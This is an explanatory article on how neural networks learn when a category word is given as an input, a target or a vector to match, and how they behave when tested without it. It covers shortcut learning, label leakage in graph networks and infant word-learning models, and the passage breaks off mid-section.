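# Training neural networks with category words and testing them without: shortcuts, label embeddings, zero-shot classification and instructions

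## Where a category word can enter a network

Artificial neural networks are among the main tools for classification, which means assigning things to categories. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. People usually train it on examples whose categories they already know, such as photographs labeled with the names of the animals in them. In ordinary use the name is missing, because people use the network to find it. But there are several ways to give a network the name during training, and in some of them the name is part of the network's input. Engineers care whether such a network can still classify things without the name, and so do psychologists, who build small networks to study how learning words shapes infants' categories.

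### Measurements, weights and errors

A dataset might contain four measurements for each of a few hundred cats, dogs and horses: shoulder height, body weight, muzzle length and tail length. The four numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, form the animal's input vector, x. A medium-sized dog might have x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4). The category word, w, is "cat", "dog" or "horse" and is separate from x.

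The simplest network computes one score per category. For each category, it multiplies every input measurement, or feature, by a weight, which sets how strongly that feature raises or lowers the score. It then sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. With four features and three animal categories, the network has 12 weights and 3 biases, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Training searches for good values for these 15 numbers.

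The chapter *Softmax Regression* in the current edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* works through one step of that search with the categories cat, chicken and dog. The same arithmetic works for cat, dog and horse. Suppose the three scores for our dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0.10 for horse. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. It is about 0.37 here, and would be about 2.3 if the right answer were horse.

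To reduce the error, the training procedure subtracts the correct probabilities from the predicted ones, which here gives (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). It then changes each weight in the direction opposite to the difference for its category, in proportion to the measurement that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 1 and a shoulder height of 0.4, the weight from shoulder height to the dog score rises by 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.12, and the weight from shoulder height to the cat score falls by 0.4 × 0.21, or about 0.08. A training run consists of thousands of such steps.

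Most networks have further layers between the measurements and the scores. A hidden layer computes h = g(Ax + b), where A is a table of weights, b a list of biases and g a simple nonlinear function. The network computes its scores from h instead of x. h is the animal's hidden representation, which training shapes as a by-product of reducing the error. Two animals with rather different measurements can end up with nearly the same h.

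### The word as a code and the word as a vector

The word has to become numbers too. Numbering cat, dog and horse as 1, 2 and 3 is a poor choice because squared error would then penalize mistaking a cat for a horse four times as much as mistaking it for a dog, purely due to the order of the list. The standard remedy is the one-hot code, which has one position per category and a single 1. Cat is (1, 0, 0), dog is (0, 1, 0) and horse is (0, 0, 1). Dive into Deep Learning points out that every pair of codes is exactly √2 apart. The codes therefore don't place a cat nearer to a dog than to a horse, and swapping two of them throughout would make no substantive difference.

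A word vector is a longer list of numbers that carries more information. A program learns it from text, on the principle that words with similar uses should have similar vectors. The classic method, word2vec, starts from random vectors and adjusts them step by step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two variants, one that predicts the surrounding words from a given word and one that predicts a word from its surroundings. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) gives the example that, after such training, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" lie closer to each other than either does to the vector for "car", although "cat" and "car" are spelled more alike. It puts the usual length of vectors in text-embedding models at 768 to 4,096 numbers.

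A known weakness of word2vec is that it gives each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a river bank or a savings bank. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that current language models compute a vector that changes with the rest of the sentence. A label embedding is a vector that stands for a whole category and lies near the vectors of related categories.

### Three arrangements

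In ordinary supervised classification, the word is the **target**, f(x) = w. The network receives the four measurements and must produce the word. The experimenter uses the word during training only to calculate the error. At test the experimenter stops calculating the error, and the network still receives the same kind of input.

The network can receive the **word as an input** alongside the measurements, so that f(x, w) = y. With a one-hot code, our dog becomes seven numbers, (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 1, 0), the last three of which encode the word. Without the word, those three positions must be filled with something else, perhaps zeros, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

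If y is the category itself, the network must output (0, 1, 0) when its input already ends in (0, 1, 0). Copying the word is then a shortcut that gives the right answer without using the measurements.

If y is something else, the word narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it. For example, y can be the input itself, as in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, often from a damaged copy. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) uses an autoencoder without any words to model a person who only becomes familiar with a set of things. Adding the word w to the input would make the task f(x, w) = x. The word "dog" helps a little in reconstructing a particular dog, but it doesn't determine how long that dog's tail is.

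In a language model, y is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and "horse" early in a sentence makes some continuations more likely. In robotics, y can be an action. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) writes the robot's policy as a = π(o, l), where o is the current camera image (sometimes with readings from the robot's own body), l is an instruction in words, and a is a list of low-level commands such as joint velocities. The instruction stays the same for the whole task while the observation changes at every step, so the instruction alone could not determine the movements.

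**Word as a vector to match: s(x, w).** The third arrangement produces a score for how well an input and a word fit together. A common form appears in Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*:

s(x, w) = θ(x)ᵀ M φ(w)

Here θ(x) is a vector for the input, φ(w) is a vector for the word, and M is a table of weights that training adjusts. Suppose θ(x) and M together turn our dog into the vector (0.7, 0.5), and the word vectors are (0.9, 0.2) for cat, (0.8, 0.5) for dog and (0.2, 0.9) for horse. The system multiplies the dog's vector by each word vector, position by position, and adds the products. This gives 0.73 for cat, 0.81 for dog and 0.59 for horse, so the system picks dog, the word with the highest score.

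Both f(x, w) and s(x, w) take a word as input, but in matching, whoever runs the test supplies the same list of candidate words for every animal and no one has to know which is right. Matching is also closely related to the first arrangement. If φ(w) is a one-hot code, each word selects its own column of M, and the score becomes the simplest network's weighted sum without the bias. The two arrangements differ only when the word vectors have some structure of their own.

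### Three tests, and two meanings of "unlabelled"

"It works without the words" can describe the result of three quite different experiments.

The most common test without category words uses new examples of known categories. For example, an experimenter trains a network on cats, dogs and horses, then gives it the measurements of a dog that was not in the training set, without the word "dog". The network succeeds only if something it learned from the training dogs also holds for this one.

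A second experiment presents the same animals as in training, but without their words. A network could succeed by memorising every animal, so a good result is not evidence of generalisation. The test can show whether the word had a lasting effect on how the network represents the animal. Psychologists run this test on infants. In *Learned Labels Shape Pre‐speech Infants’ Object Representations*, infants learned a word for one of two objects and later saw both in silence. They looked longer at the named object. Because the researchers varied which object got the name, they attribute the difference to the label. They leave open whether seeing the object called up its word, or whether the name had changed the representation so that the object seemed more novel.

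The third experiment tests the network on categories that were absent from training, such as zebras. This is zero-shot classification, and it requires some other source of information about the word "zebra", because training included no examples labelled with it. Xian and colleagues distinguish a version in which the network can answer only with new categories from a generalised version in which it can also answer with old ones. The first is much easier, since a network choosing between "zebra" and "giraffe" can't mistakenly answer "horse".

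The word "unlabelled" is also ambiguous, because the label can be missing in training or at test. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) is about labels missing in training. Children and image-classifying networks learned invented categories with labels on only some of the trials, such as one in six or three in six, and the networks' accuracy rose with the number of labelled trials. "Unlabelled data" often has this meaning in machine learning. In the following sections, an unlabelled input is one presented at test without its category word, regardless of how the network was trained.

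### Measuring abstraction

In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Benna and colleagues define abstraction as finding a feature that several examples share, and add that knowing this feature allows generalisation to new examples. Their definition suggests measuring both whether a network finds the shared feature and whether it generalises to new examples.

Thériault and colleagues measured how learning category names changes the distances between examples inside the network. They recorded the hidden representation of every example twice, first after the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct the examples and again after the network had learned to name their categories. They then calculated how much the average distance had changed within each category and between the two categories. In their simulations, each example was a list of features with values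 of 1 or −1. Some features followed the category and the rest were random. Learning the names generally brought members of a category closer together and moved the categories farther apart, and both effects grew as fewer features followed the category. With very few such features, though, the separation weakened because the network discarded so many irrelevant dimensions that all the distances shrank.

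Raw distances are awkward for that reason, and a ratio is safer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, use an index of class separation:

R² = 1 − (average distance within categories) / (average distance overall)

The distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two hidden representations, so their overall scale doesn't affect it. If two dogs are on average 0.1 apart and two animals of any kind are 0.4 apart, the index is 0.75.

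Theory gives good reason to expect this rearrangement when the word is the target. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, prove that minimising the average cross-entropy entails maximising the information that the last hidden layer carries about the category. In wide networks, this stretches the hidden space near the boundaries between categories and contracts it elsewhere. A small change in the measurements of an animal halfway between cat and dog then moves h much further than the same change in an unmistakable horse. The stretching is greatest near the boundary, though in general not exactly on it. *Categorical Perception* (2020) reports that such effects get stronger in deeper layers. The model of infant learning in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* also suggests that labels make objects of the same category more alike inside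 the network.

In the extreme case, called neural collapse, every dog would have the same hidden representation. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that measurements of real networks do not support complete collapse, so it is best to treat compactness as a matter of degree.

The other half of the definition is tested by measuring transfer. For new examples of old categories, accuracy on animals outside the training set is enough. For new categories, researchers usually use a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed it animals of the new kinds, and train only a simple classifier on the resulting hidden representations. Unlike zero-shot classification, a probe uses labelled examples of the new categories. It measures whether the earlier training produced a representation in which those categories are easy to tell apart.

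The two measures often disagree for new categories. Kornblith and colleagues trained image networks on the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection with nine different error functions. Moving from ordinary cross-entropy to a variant based on cosines raised class separation from 0.35 to 0.64 and accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 77.9%. But a probe's accuracy on models of car, which the network had not trained on, fell from 60.3% to 36.7%. Across the error functions, the rank correlation between separation and transfer was −0.93. The drop in accuracy on the cars appeared only with the network frozen; when the researchers retrained all the weights on the cars, both versions reached 91.3%. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found the same tendency among the layers of a single network, with a correlation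 of −0.60 between collapse and performance on new categories.

The likely explanation is that a network which packs all dogs into one point has lost whatever distinguishes a terrier from a greyhound, and a later task may need that information. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds that networks trained without category names learn a new category from a few examples more easily when categories are compact along the directions that separate them. Variation in other directions can remain. A single figure such as R² does not separate these two kinds of variation, so a claim that words made a network more abstract needs a transfer result as well as a distance measurement.

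## When the word is always supplied as an input

A network that always receives the category word as an input can copy it, but training need not end in pure copying, because other solutions may fit the training examples equally well. A model with two cues, the word and a set of noisy measurements, is simple enough to solve by hand. The solution depends on the error function and on whether any training examples omitted the word.

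### A model with two cues

Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, where dogs and cats are equally common. The word cue w equals y, except on a share p of the training examples, where the experimenter replaces it with 0. The measurements are x = yμ + ε, where μ describes the typical dog, −μ describes the typical cat, and ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ² in each measurement. The network predicts y as u·w + v·x, where u is the word's weight and v is the list of weights on the measurements. Training minimises the average squared difference between this prediction and y.

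We write S = |μ|²/σ² for the strength of the signal in the measurements relative to their noise, and m = v·μ for the average output that the measurements alone produce for a dog.

When the word is present, the error is y(1 − u − m) − v·ε, and its average square is (1 − u − m)² + σ²|v|². When the word is missing, u drops out and the average square is (1 − m)² + σ²|v|². The total is therefore

L = (1 − p)(1 − u − m)² + p(1 − m)² + σ²|v|²

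For any given m, the shortest v points along μ, which turns the last term into m²/S. The word's weight u appears only in the first term, and u = 1 − m makes that term zero. This leaves p(1 − m)² + m²/S. Setting its derivative to zero gives m/S = p(1 − m), and so

m = pS/(1 + pS) and u = 1 − m

With S = 4, the solution is as follows.

| Share of examples without the word (p) | Output from measurements (m) | Weight on the word (u) | Accuracy without words |
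|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% (chance) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 97.7% |

When the word is always present (p = 0), the model gives the measurements no weight because they are noisy and the word isn't. Relying on them adds m²/S to the error, with nothing to offset it. Examples without the word add a second term, p(1 − m)², which shrinks as m rises toward 1.

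The size of m doesn't affect the results in the last column because it cancels out. Without the word, the output for a dog has mean m and standard deviation m/√S. It has the wrong sign only if it falls more than √S = 2 standard deviations below the mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. At p = 0.1 a typical dog produces an output of 0.29 instead of 1, so the network is far less confident, but it makes the same decisions as a network trained without words, and no classifier could do better with these measurements.

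That result assumes unlimited data. With 1,000 training examples and p = 0.01, only ten examples lack the word, and those ten provide nearly all the training signal for using the measurements. Ten examples are too few to find good weights for many measurements.

### Features that training acquires and then discards

The table gives the end point of training, but a network that always receives the word does use the measurements before it gets there. Suppose σ = 1 and |μ|² = 4, all weights start at zero, and each step changes every weight by 0.01 times the average product of the error and that weight's input. With p = 0, each step adds 0.01(1 − u − m) to u and 0.01[4(1 − u − m) − m] to m.

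At first m grows four times as fast as u, because the measurements together carry a larger signal than the single word. After about 60 steps, m peaks at about 0.62, while u is only 0.23. By then little error remains to push m up, but the noise in the measurements still pushes it down, and u slowly grows to compensate. After 1,000 steps m has fallen to 0.13, and after 2,000 steps to 0.02.

The output keeps the right sign as it fades, so an experimenter who stopped training early would find good accuracy without words. But in a real network, a small constant bias or interference from other inputs can easily outweigh an output of 0.02. The unlearning is also incomplete if there are fewer training examples than weights. Many settings of the weights then give zero error, and gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one with the smallest weights, which uses both cues.

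### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two categories, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·output)). It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little by enlarging the weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a linear rule can classify all the training examples correctly, a linear model's weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one with the maximum margin, where the training example closest to the boundary is as far from it as possible.

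In the two-cue model, an example's distance from the boundary is u + v·(yx), where u is the word's weight, v holds the measurements' weights, and the squares of all the weights sum to 1. Suppose the measurements alone could separate the training dogs from the training cats with a margin of γ. If v has length b and points in the best direction, the closest example is at a distance of u + bγ. Maximising this subject to u² + b² = 1 gives b = γu. The measurements therefore permanently keep γ times the word's weight, even though the word was always supplied. If γ = 0.5, b is half of u.

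If the dogs and cats overlap, as they do with unlimited data, the measurements' share of the total weight falls towards zero, but only because u keeps growing. The measurement weights v settle at μ/σ², which is still the ideal direction. So in this linear model, logistic loss preserves the measurement weights that squared error destroys, and the network still classifies 97.7% of animals correctly without their words.

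A misleading word can do more harm than a missing one. With γ = 0.5, the word contributes u to the score of the closest examples and the measurements contribute only bγ, a quarter as much. Removing the word leaves the right answer for these examples, but substituting the wrong word reverses it. Many experiments on shortcuts use misleading cues, so their results can make the effect of a missing word look worse than it is.

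This reassurance has limits. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction converges extremely slowly, only logarithmically as the loss falls. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the maximum-margin result to linear networks of any depth for error functions that fall off faster than any polynomial, but the result fails for functions that fall off more slowly. Most importantly, a linear model is given its features, whereas a deep network that classifies photographs has to construct features such as ears and muzzles during training, and it needs an error signal to do so.

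### Competition between cues

Psychologists described this kind of competition long before deep learning. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that a cue, such as a light or a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food or a shock:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is its change on a single trial. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. Using this total makes the cues compete, since a cue gains strength only to the extent that the others have left the outcome unpredicted.

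This rule is the same as gradient descent for a linear network trained on squared error. The term in brackets is the prediction error, y − (u·w + v·x). The rule was partly a response to Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking. Kamin first taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The rats learned little about the light. The two-cue model reproduces this result because if u is already 1 when the measurements first appear, the error is zero and v never changes. Some models of infant word learning treat an object's label as one more feature, so the label competes with the object's visible features in the same way.

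A related effect, called *gradient starvation*, occurs in networks trained on cross-entropy. Each example changes the weights in proportion to one minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the word alone already raises that probability to 0.999, the example has a thousandth of its greatest possible effect, and the network must learn any remaining features from that small gradient.

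*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term with a theorem about a small network. Every example of one category contains feature 1, a fraction λ of them also contain feature 2, and neither feature occurs in the other category. (This λ is unrelated to Rescorla and Wagner's.) If training stops once the network gives every example of the category a probability of at least 1 − δ, then its probability for an input with only feature 2 is at most

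1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ)))

With λ = 0.1 and a required confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%, even though feature 2 perfectly indicates the category. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, but the researchers also tested a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, so that brightness gave away the answer much as a category word would. The network classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, even though whiskers and the animals' shapes had been visible throughout training. Untouched photographs also vary in brightness, so the cue was probably misleading on some of them, which would explain a score below 50%.

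*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect more precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that training with cross-entropy has this effect in a very wide network with two interacting features of unequal strength. In a small two-dimensional example, the network kept ignoring one feature despite longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and a different optimiser. The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can learn either to play chess or to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, it has no remaining error from which to learn chess.

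Their experiment with handwritten digits tests whether both can be learned. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, the color of the digit agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, and at test only 10% of the time. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, no network relying on shape could exceed 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% at test, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on gray digits. The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, and accuracy rose to 68.4%. (They tuned all the methods using the test conditions, so these figures are optimistic.)

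The penalized network still used color. On blank colored images, both it and the ordinary network answered according to the color and were right only 9.4% of the time. The ordinary network was completely confident in those answers, but the penalized network was less confident, and evidence from the shape could outweigh the color.

### Several kinds of input

A category word and a photograph are different kinds of input, often called modalities, and networks that combine modalities have a similar problem. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that such a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest and neglects the others. They measured reliance by cutting off the information that one branch of the network receives from the other and recording the relative loss in accuracy. In a network that recognised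 hand gestures from color video and depth video, the loss was 0.63 when the color branch was cut off from depth and 0.01 when the depth branch was cut off from color.

In the most extreme test by Wu and colleagues, each example consisted of a gray image of a digit and a colored one. The color was a strong clue to the digit during training but a weak one during testing. A network trained on the gray images alone reached 99.1% accuracy, while one trained on both reached only 45.3%, even though it received the same gray images. Wu and colleagues then monitored how fast the network was learning from each input. When one input fell behind, they temporarily replaced the signal that controlled its branch with an average, which forced the network to learn more from that input. Accuracy rose to 91.0%.

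They also trained networks on two identical copies of the gray image. Many networks still relied mainly on one copy, but across many runs they favored neither copy overall. This suggests that chance alone can start an imbalance, and that a difference between the inputs determines which one networks usually favor. A penalty that pushes weights towards zero made the imbalance worse, which fits the idea that such a penalty discourages networks from learning a second way to reach the same answer.

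Neglecting an input doesn't always reduce accuracy much. On gestures and on three-dimensional objects seen from two sides, ordinary joint training slightly outperformed the best single input, and balancing added at most 1.3 percentage points to the average accuracy. The word can also be the neglected input. For example, a robot may learn to ignore its instruction if the camera image already predicts what it should do.

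Later, *Modality Competition* (2022) proved that when a network combines its inputs only at a late stage, joint training can do worse than training on the best input alone. With a single input, no other input interferes with learning its features in the first phase of training. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) also proved that, under its assumptions, joint training learns fewer features from each input than separate training does.

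The input that a network learns first is not necessarily the more useful one. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) shows that the order depends on the statistics of the data and can be unrelated to how much each input reduces the error. The two-cue model also relies more on the noisy measurements at first, even though it ends up relying on the perfect word. It makes this shift because, under squared error, a small remaining error keeps moving weight from the measurements to the word. In a deep network trained on cross-entropy, the error signal may fade before this shift happens.

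Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that networks rely on shortcuts even when the stable feature fully determines the category and the shortcut adds no information. This revises the usual explanation, that a network uses a shortcut because it improves predictions on the training data. In a linear model, they traced the reliance to the preference for a maximum margin. The formula b = γu makes their result easier to understand. Measurements that separate the categories perfectly, but by a small distance, receive little weight beside a cue that separates them by a large distance. They proposed error functions that favor equal margins for all examples, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

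However, equal margins would not solve the problem when the category word is always correct. In the two-cue model, the word alone gives every example the same margin, while the measurements add noise that makes the margins unequal. Spectral decoupling has the same limitation, because the word alone can give every example the ideal output. These methods can work when the shortcut is sometimes wrong, but if it is always right, some training examples have to lack it.

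### Labels as inputs in graph networks

The most direct evidence on category words as inputs comes from graph neural networks, which classify items connected by links. In ogbn-arxiv, a standard test collection, the items are 169,343 computer science papers, the links are citations, and the categories are 40 subject areas. The network classifies a paper using numbers derived from its title and abstract, plus information passed through the links from other papers. Papers tend to cite others on the same subject, so the known subjects of linked papers are useful inputs.

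When labels are supplied as inputs, a training paper's own subject is among them, while a test paper has only zeros in that position. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Masked Label Prediction*, call this label leakage and warn that it leads to poor test performance. Their system, UniMP, hides the labels of a random share of the training papers at each training step and has the network predict them. They borrowed the idea from language models that learn by filling in missing words. Keeping about 62.5% of the labels visible worked best on ogbn-arxiv.

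Yu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Enhanced Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Node Classification*, measured the effect of omitting this precaution. Their network represents each subject as an extra item, linked to the training papers on that subject. They trained it with every training label supplied as an input, and again with half the labels as inputs and the other half as targets, choosing a new split each round.

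| Training on ogbn-arxiv | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels as inputs | 84.8% | 72.9% |
| All training labels as inputs | 96.1% | 67.5% |
| Half the labels as inputs, the other half as targets | 84.7% | 73.4% |

Leakage raised training accuracy by 11 percentage points and lowered test accuracy by 5. A score that gives every subject equal weight fell more, from 0.53 to 0.38, so performance evidently dropped most on subjects with few papers.

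Even so, 67.5% is far above chance with 40 subjects. The test papers lacked their own labels but kept their text features and their neighbours' labels, so much of the useful information was still available. Yu and colleagues also tested the version of each network that did best on a separate validation set. If useful features emerge early and then fade, as in the two-cue model, this would tend to select a version from before the worst of the decline.

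Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Propagate Alone?*, worked out what hiding labels does in a linear graph network trained on squared error. If every label is an input, they note, copying is enough to minimise the error. Now suppose that each label is an input with probability α and otherwise a target. Apart from a constant factor, they proved that the average error equals

(error when predicting each item without its own label) + ((1 − α)/α) · ‖ΓW‖²

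W contains the weights on the labels, and Γ depends on the links and the training labels. The first term removes the direct path from an item's label to its own prediction, so copying the label no longer helps. The second term penalizes reliance on labels in general, more heavily when fewer labels are visible. For cross-entropy, they could prove only that the error with randomly hidden labels is at least as large as the error in the first term.

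Wang and colleagues compare the penalty to the effect of dropout, and the two-cue model shows why. Its error can be rewritten as

L = (1 − m − (1 − p)u)² + p(1 − p)u² + m²/S

Randomly removing the word thus has the same effect as always supplying it at its average strength, (1 − p)u, and adding a penalty on its weight.

The graph method counts errors only on items whose labels are hidden, whereas the two-cue model counts them on all examples. If the items in a graph had no links, the method would reduce to ordinary training without labels as inputs, which is equivalent to p = 1 in the two-cue model. Labels help a graph network only because one item's label gives information about another item.

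A network trained with each item's own label hidden learns to classify the item without that label, but it can still depend on the neighbours' labels. UniMP reached 73.1% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv when Shi and colleagues supplied all the training labels at test, but fell below 70% when they supplied fewer labels than in training. This was worse than a network that never received labels, which reached roughly 72%. The proportion of words missing in training therefore matters, as well as whether any are missing. The same issue arises for language models trained with tags naming the source of each text.

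Labels can also leak in a less obvious way. *Unifying Label-inputted Graph Neural Networks with Deep Equilibrium Models* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) studies a synthetic graph called Weekday, in which each item is a date and the task is to name its day of the week. The day is hard to work out from the eight numbers that describe each date, but the labels of nearby dates help a great deal. Networks without labels as inputs did no better than guessing.

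One method, Label Reuse, hides some of the training labels, predicts them, and feeds the predictions back in as inputs for another round. Its score climbed to about 30% and then dropped rapidly. As training progressed, the predictions for the hidden items came closer to the true labels, so the network was getting the answers back through its own outputs. Luo and colleagues fixed this by hiding labels and predictions again after the repeated rounds, just before calculating the error, and the score then rose steadily. They show only one run, but it is clear that hiding the original label isn't enough if a copy of it can reach the network by another path.

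## Simulations of category learning with and without words

Psychologists who model infants' category learning with neural networks usually test the networks without words, just as they test infants in silence. In training, some networks receive the word as an input, while others have to produce it. This choice affects how the networks behave when tested without the word, and it stems from a dispute about what a word is to a child.

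### One more feature, or a marker of the category

Gert Westermann and Denis Mareschal review both sides of the dispute in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*. One side regards a word as a marker that stands for the whole category. Sandra Waxman and colleagues, who called words "invitations to form categories", showed infants aged 6 to 15 months a series of objects of one kind, such as dinosaurs. Some infants heard a naming phrase ("Look, it's a toma!"), and others heard a phrase without a name or a series of tones. Infants tend to look longer at new things. Afterwards, only those who had heard the name looked longer at a fish than at another dinosaur, apparently because they had formed a category that excluded the fish. A child can also use a marker to infer things they can't see. For example, a child who hears that an odd-looking animal is a dog can expect it to bark.

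Vladimir Sloutsky and colleagues argue instead that words are, for young children, features like any other, and that two objects with the same name seem more alike for the same reason that two red objects do. In one of their experiments, four- and five-year-olds saw a target picture and two alternatives. One alternative looked more like the target, but when the other shared the target's name, the children judged that one to be more similar. The marker view doesn't predict this, since a marker shouldn't change how similar two objects seem. Robinson and Sloutsky also explain the results with infants differently. They argue that sounds interfere with looking, and that familiar sounds such as words interfere less than tones. This explains the results for infants who heard tones better than the results for those who heard a phrase without a name.

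A later experiment is harder to explain by interference. Ten-month-olds saw eight cartoon animals that changed gradually from one form into another. The infants formed a single category when they saw the animals in silence or heard one name for all eight. They formed two categories when they heard one name for half of the animals and a second name for the rest. Infants heard words in both naming conditions, so the difference must come from which animals shared a name.

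Westermann and Mareschal concluded that names clearly move the boundaries of infants' categories, but that it was still unclear whether a word acts on the same level as shape and color. In a neural network, a word that acts as a feature belongs among the inputs, while a word that marks a category can be an output the network produces from the features.

### Words as outputs

Westermann and Mareschal chose the second option. Their model joins the hidden layers of two autoencoders, a fast-learning one that represents what an infant picks up during an experiment and a slow-learning one that represents knowledge from everyday life. The model learned from photographs of 208 objects in 26 categories, with each object described by 18 numbers, such as its height, its number of protrusions and the distance between its eyes. The word units were attached only to the output of the slow network. Each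 time an object appeared, it had a 50% chance of being named. When it was named, the training procedure compared the network's word with the right one and adjusted the weights; otherwise, the network learned only to reproduce the object.

The presentations without a name only meant that the network was taught names less often, as infants are, since parents don't name every object in view. They weren't needed to prevent the network from copying the word, because the word was never an input.

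Without names, the hidden representations grouped the objects by shape. Most of the mammals formed one cluster, and tables, desks, chairs and chests of drawers formed another. But planes, bicycles and eagles were grouped together because each has two long, thin protrusions, either wings or handlebars. When the names were "human", "animal", "vehicle" and "furniture", the representations separated into those four groups, while similar objects within a group stayed near each other. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the average member of each category, which shows the regrouping but not accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal would expect this regrouping when the word is the target. To give an eagle and a horse the same name, the network has to represent in its hidden layer something that they share and a plane lacks.

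A second simulation tested how fast the model learned about new rabbits. One version had no earlier training. Another had been trained without names on objects from all 26 categories, including two of the eight rabbits. A third had been trained on the same objects, with their names given half of the time. Each version was then shown the other six rabbits repeatedly until the fast network could reproduce them to a set standard. Earlier training shortened this period, and training with names shortened it further, even though the new rabbits came without names. Westermann and Mareschal therefore predict that infants will get used to new members of a familiar category sooner if they know the category's name. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

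Words can also make the representations of different things more distinct. *A deep learning account of how language affects thought* (2021) describes a model that takes photographs as input. An image network, trained beforehand without category names, feeds a layer that is trained to match the meaning of the pictured object. A final layer predicts the name from that meaning. A setting called β controls how much naming errors count relative to errors in meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 10.

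The researchers gave each of 1,000 categories its own name. As β rose, the meanings moved further apart, which made the names easier to tell apart. Then they replaced names such as "rock python" and "mud turtle" with "reptile", and in separate runs did the same for amphibians, primates, birds and dogs. As β rose in these runs, the categories that shared a name moved closer together relative to the others. This trend reversed slightly at the highest values of β, where the pressure to name things correctly had damaged the whole arrangement of meanings.

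However, this model never learns entirely without language. Even at β = 0, the "meaning" of each category is a word vector learned from text, so the model measures what naming adds to knowledge that already comes from words. The researchers used word vectors for convenience and suggest that people's similarity judgments could replace them.

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, measured accuracy on new photographs, which is not available for either of the models above. They trained image networks on 30 everyday categories, such as bananas and vans, which belonged to ten broader ones, such as fruit and vehicles. One network learned only the specific names, another learned only the broad ones, and two more learned both, in opposite orders. They tested the networks on 467 photographs from a different collection,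 which they shifted, brightened, blurred or covered with noise. They counted an answer as correct if the network's hidden representation of the photograph was closer to the average for its own category than to the average for any other.

The network that learned the broad names first and the specific names second was the most robust to noise and blur, but often no more robust than the others to shifts and changes in brightness. Longer training alone can't explain the advantage, because the network that learned the names in the opposite order also had two rounds of training. When the researchers gave pictures the texture of a different object, the broad-then-specific network was also the most likely to classify them by shape. Of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 59% matched the shape.

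Ahn and colleagues also found that the hidden layers of the four networks did not differ significantly in how well they separated the categories, although the networks differed in how well they handled damaged pictures. Distances between representations were again a poor guide to performance. Calling both a banana and a lemon "fruit" made their representations more alike, but the network that had learned only the broad names still kept much of the finer detail. A linear probe on its hidden layer identified the 30 specific categories with 80% accuracy, compared with 87% for the network that had learned their names.

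### Removing a word that was an input

Capelier-Mourguy, Twomey and Westermann give the clearest comparison of words as inputs with words as outputs in *Neurocomputational models capture the effect of learned labels*. They wanted to explain the experiment described earlier, in which ten-month-old infants learned a name for one of two toys and later looked longer at that toy in silence. The toys were a castanet and a pair of wooden balls on a string.

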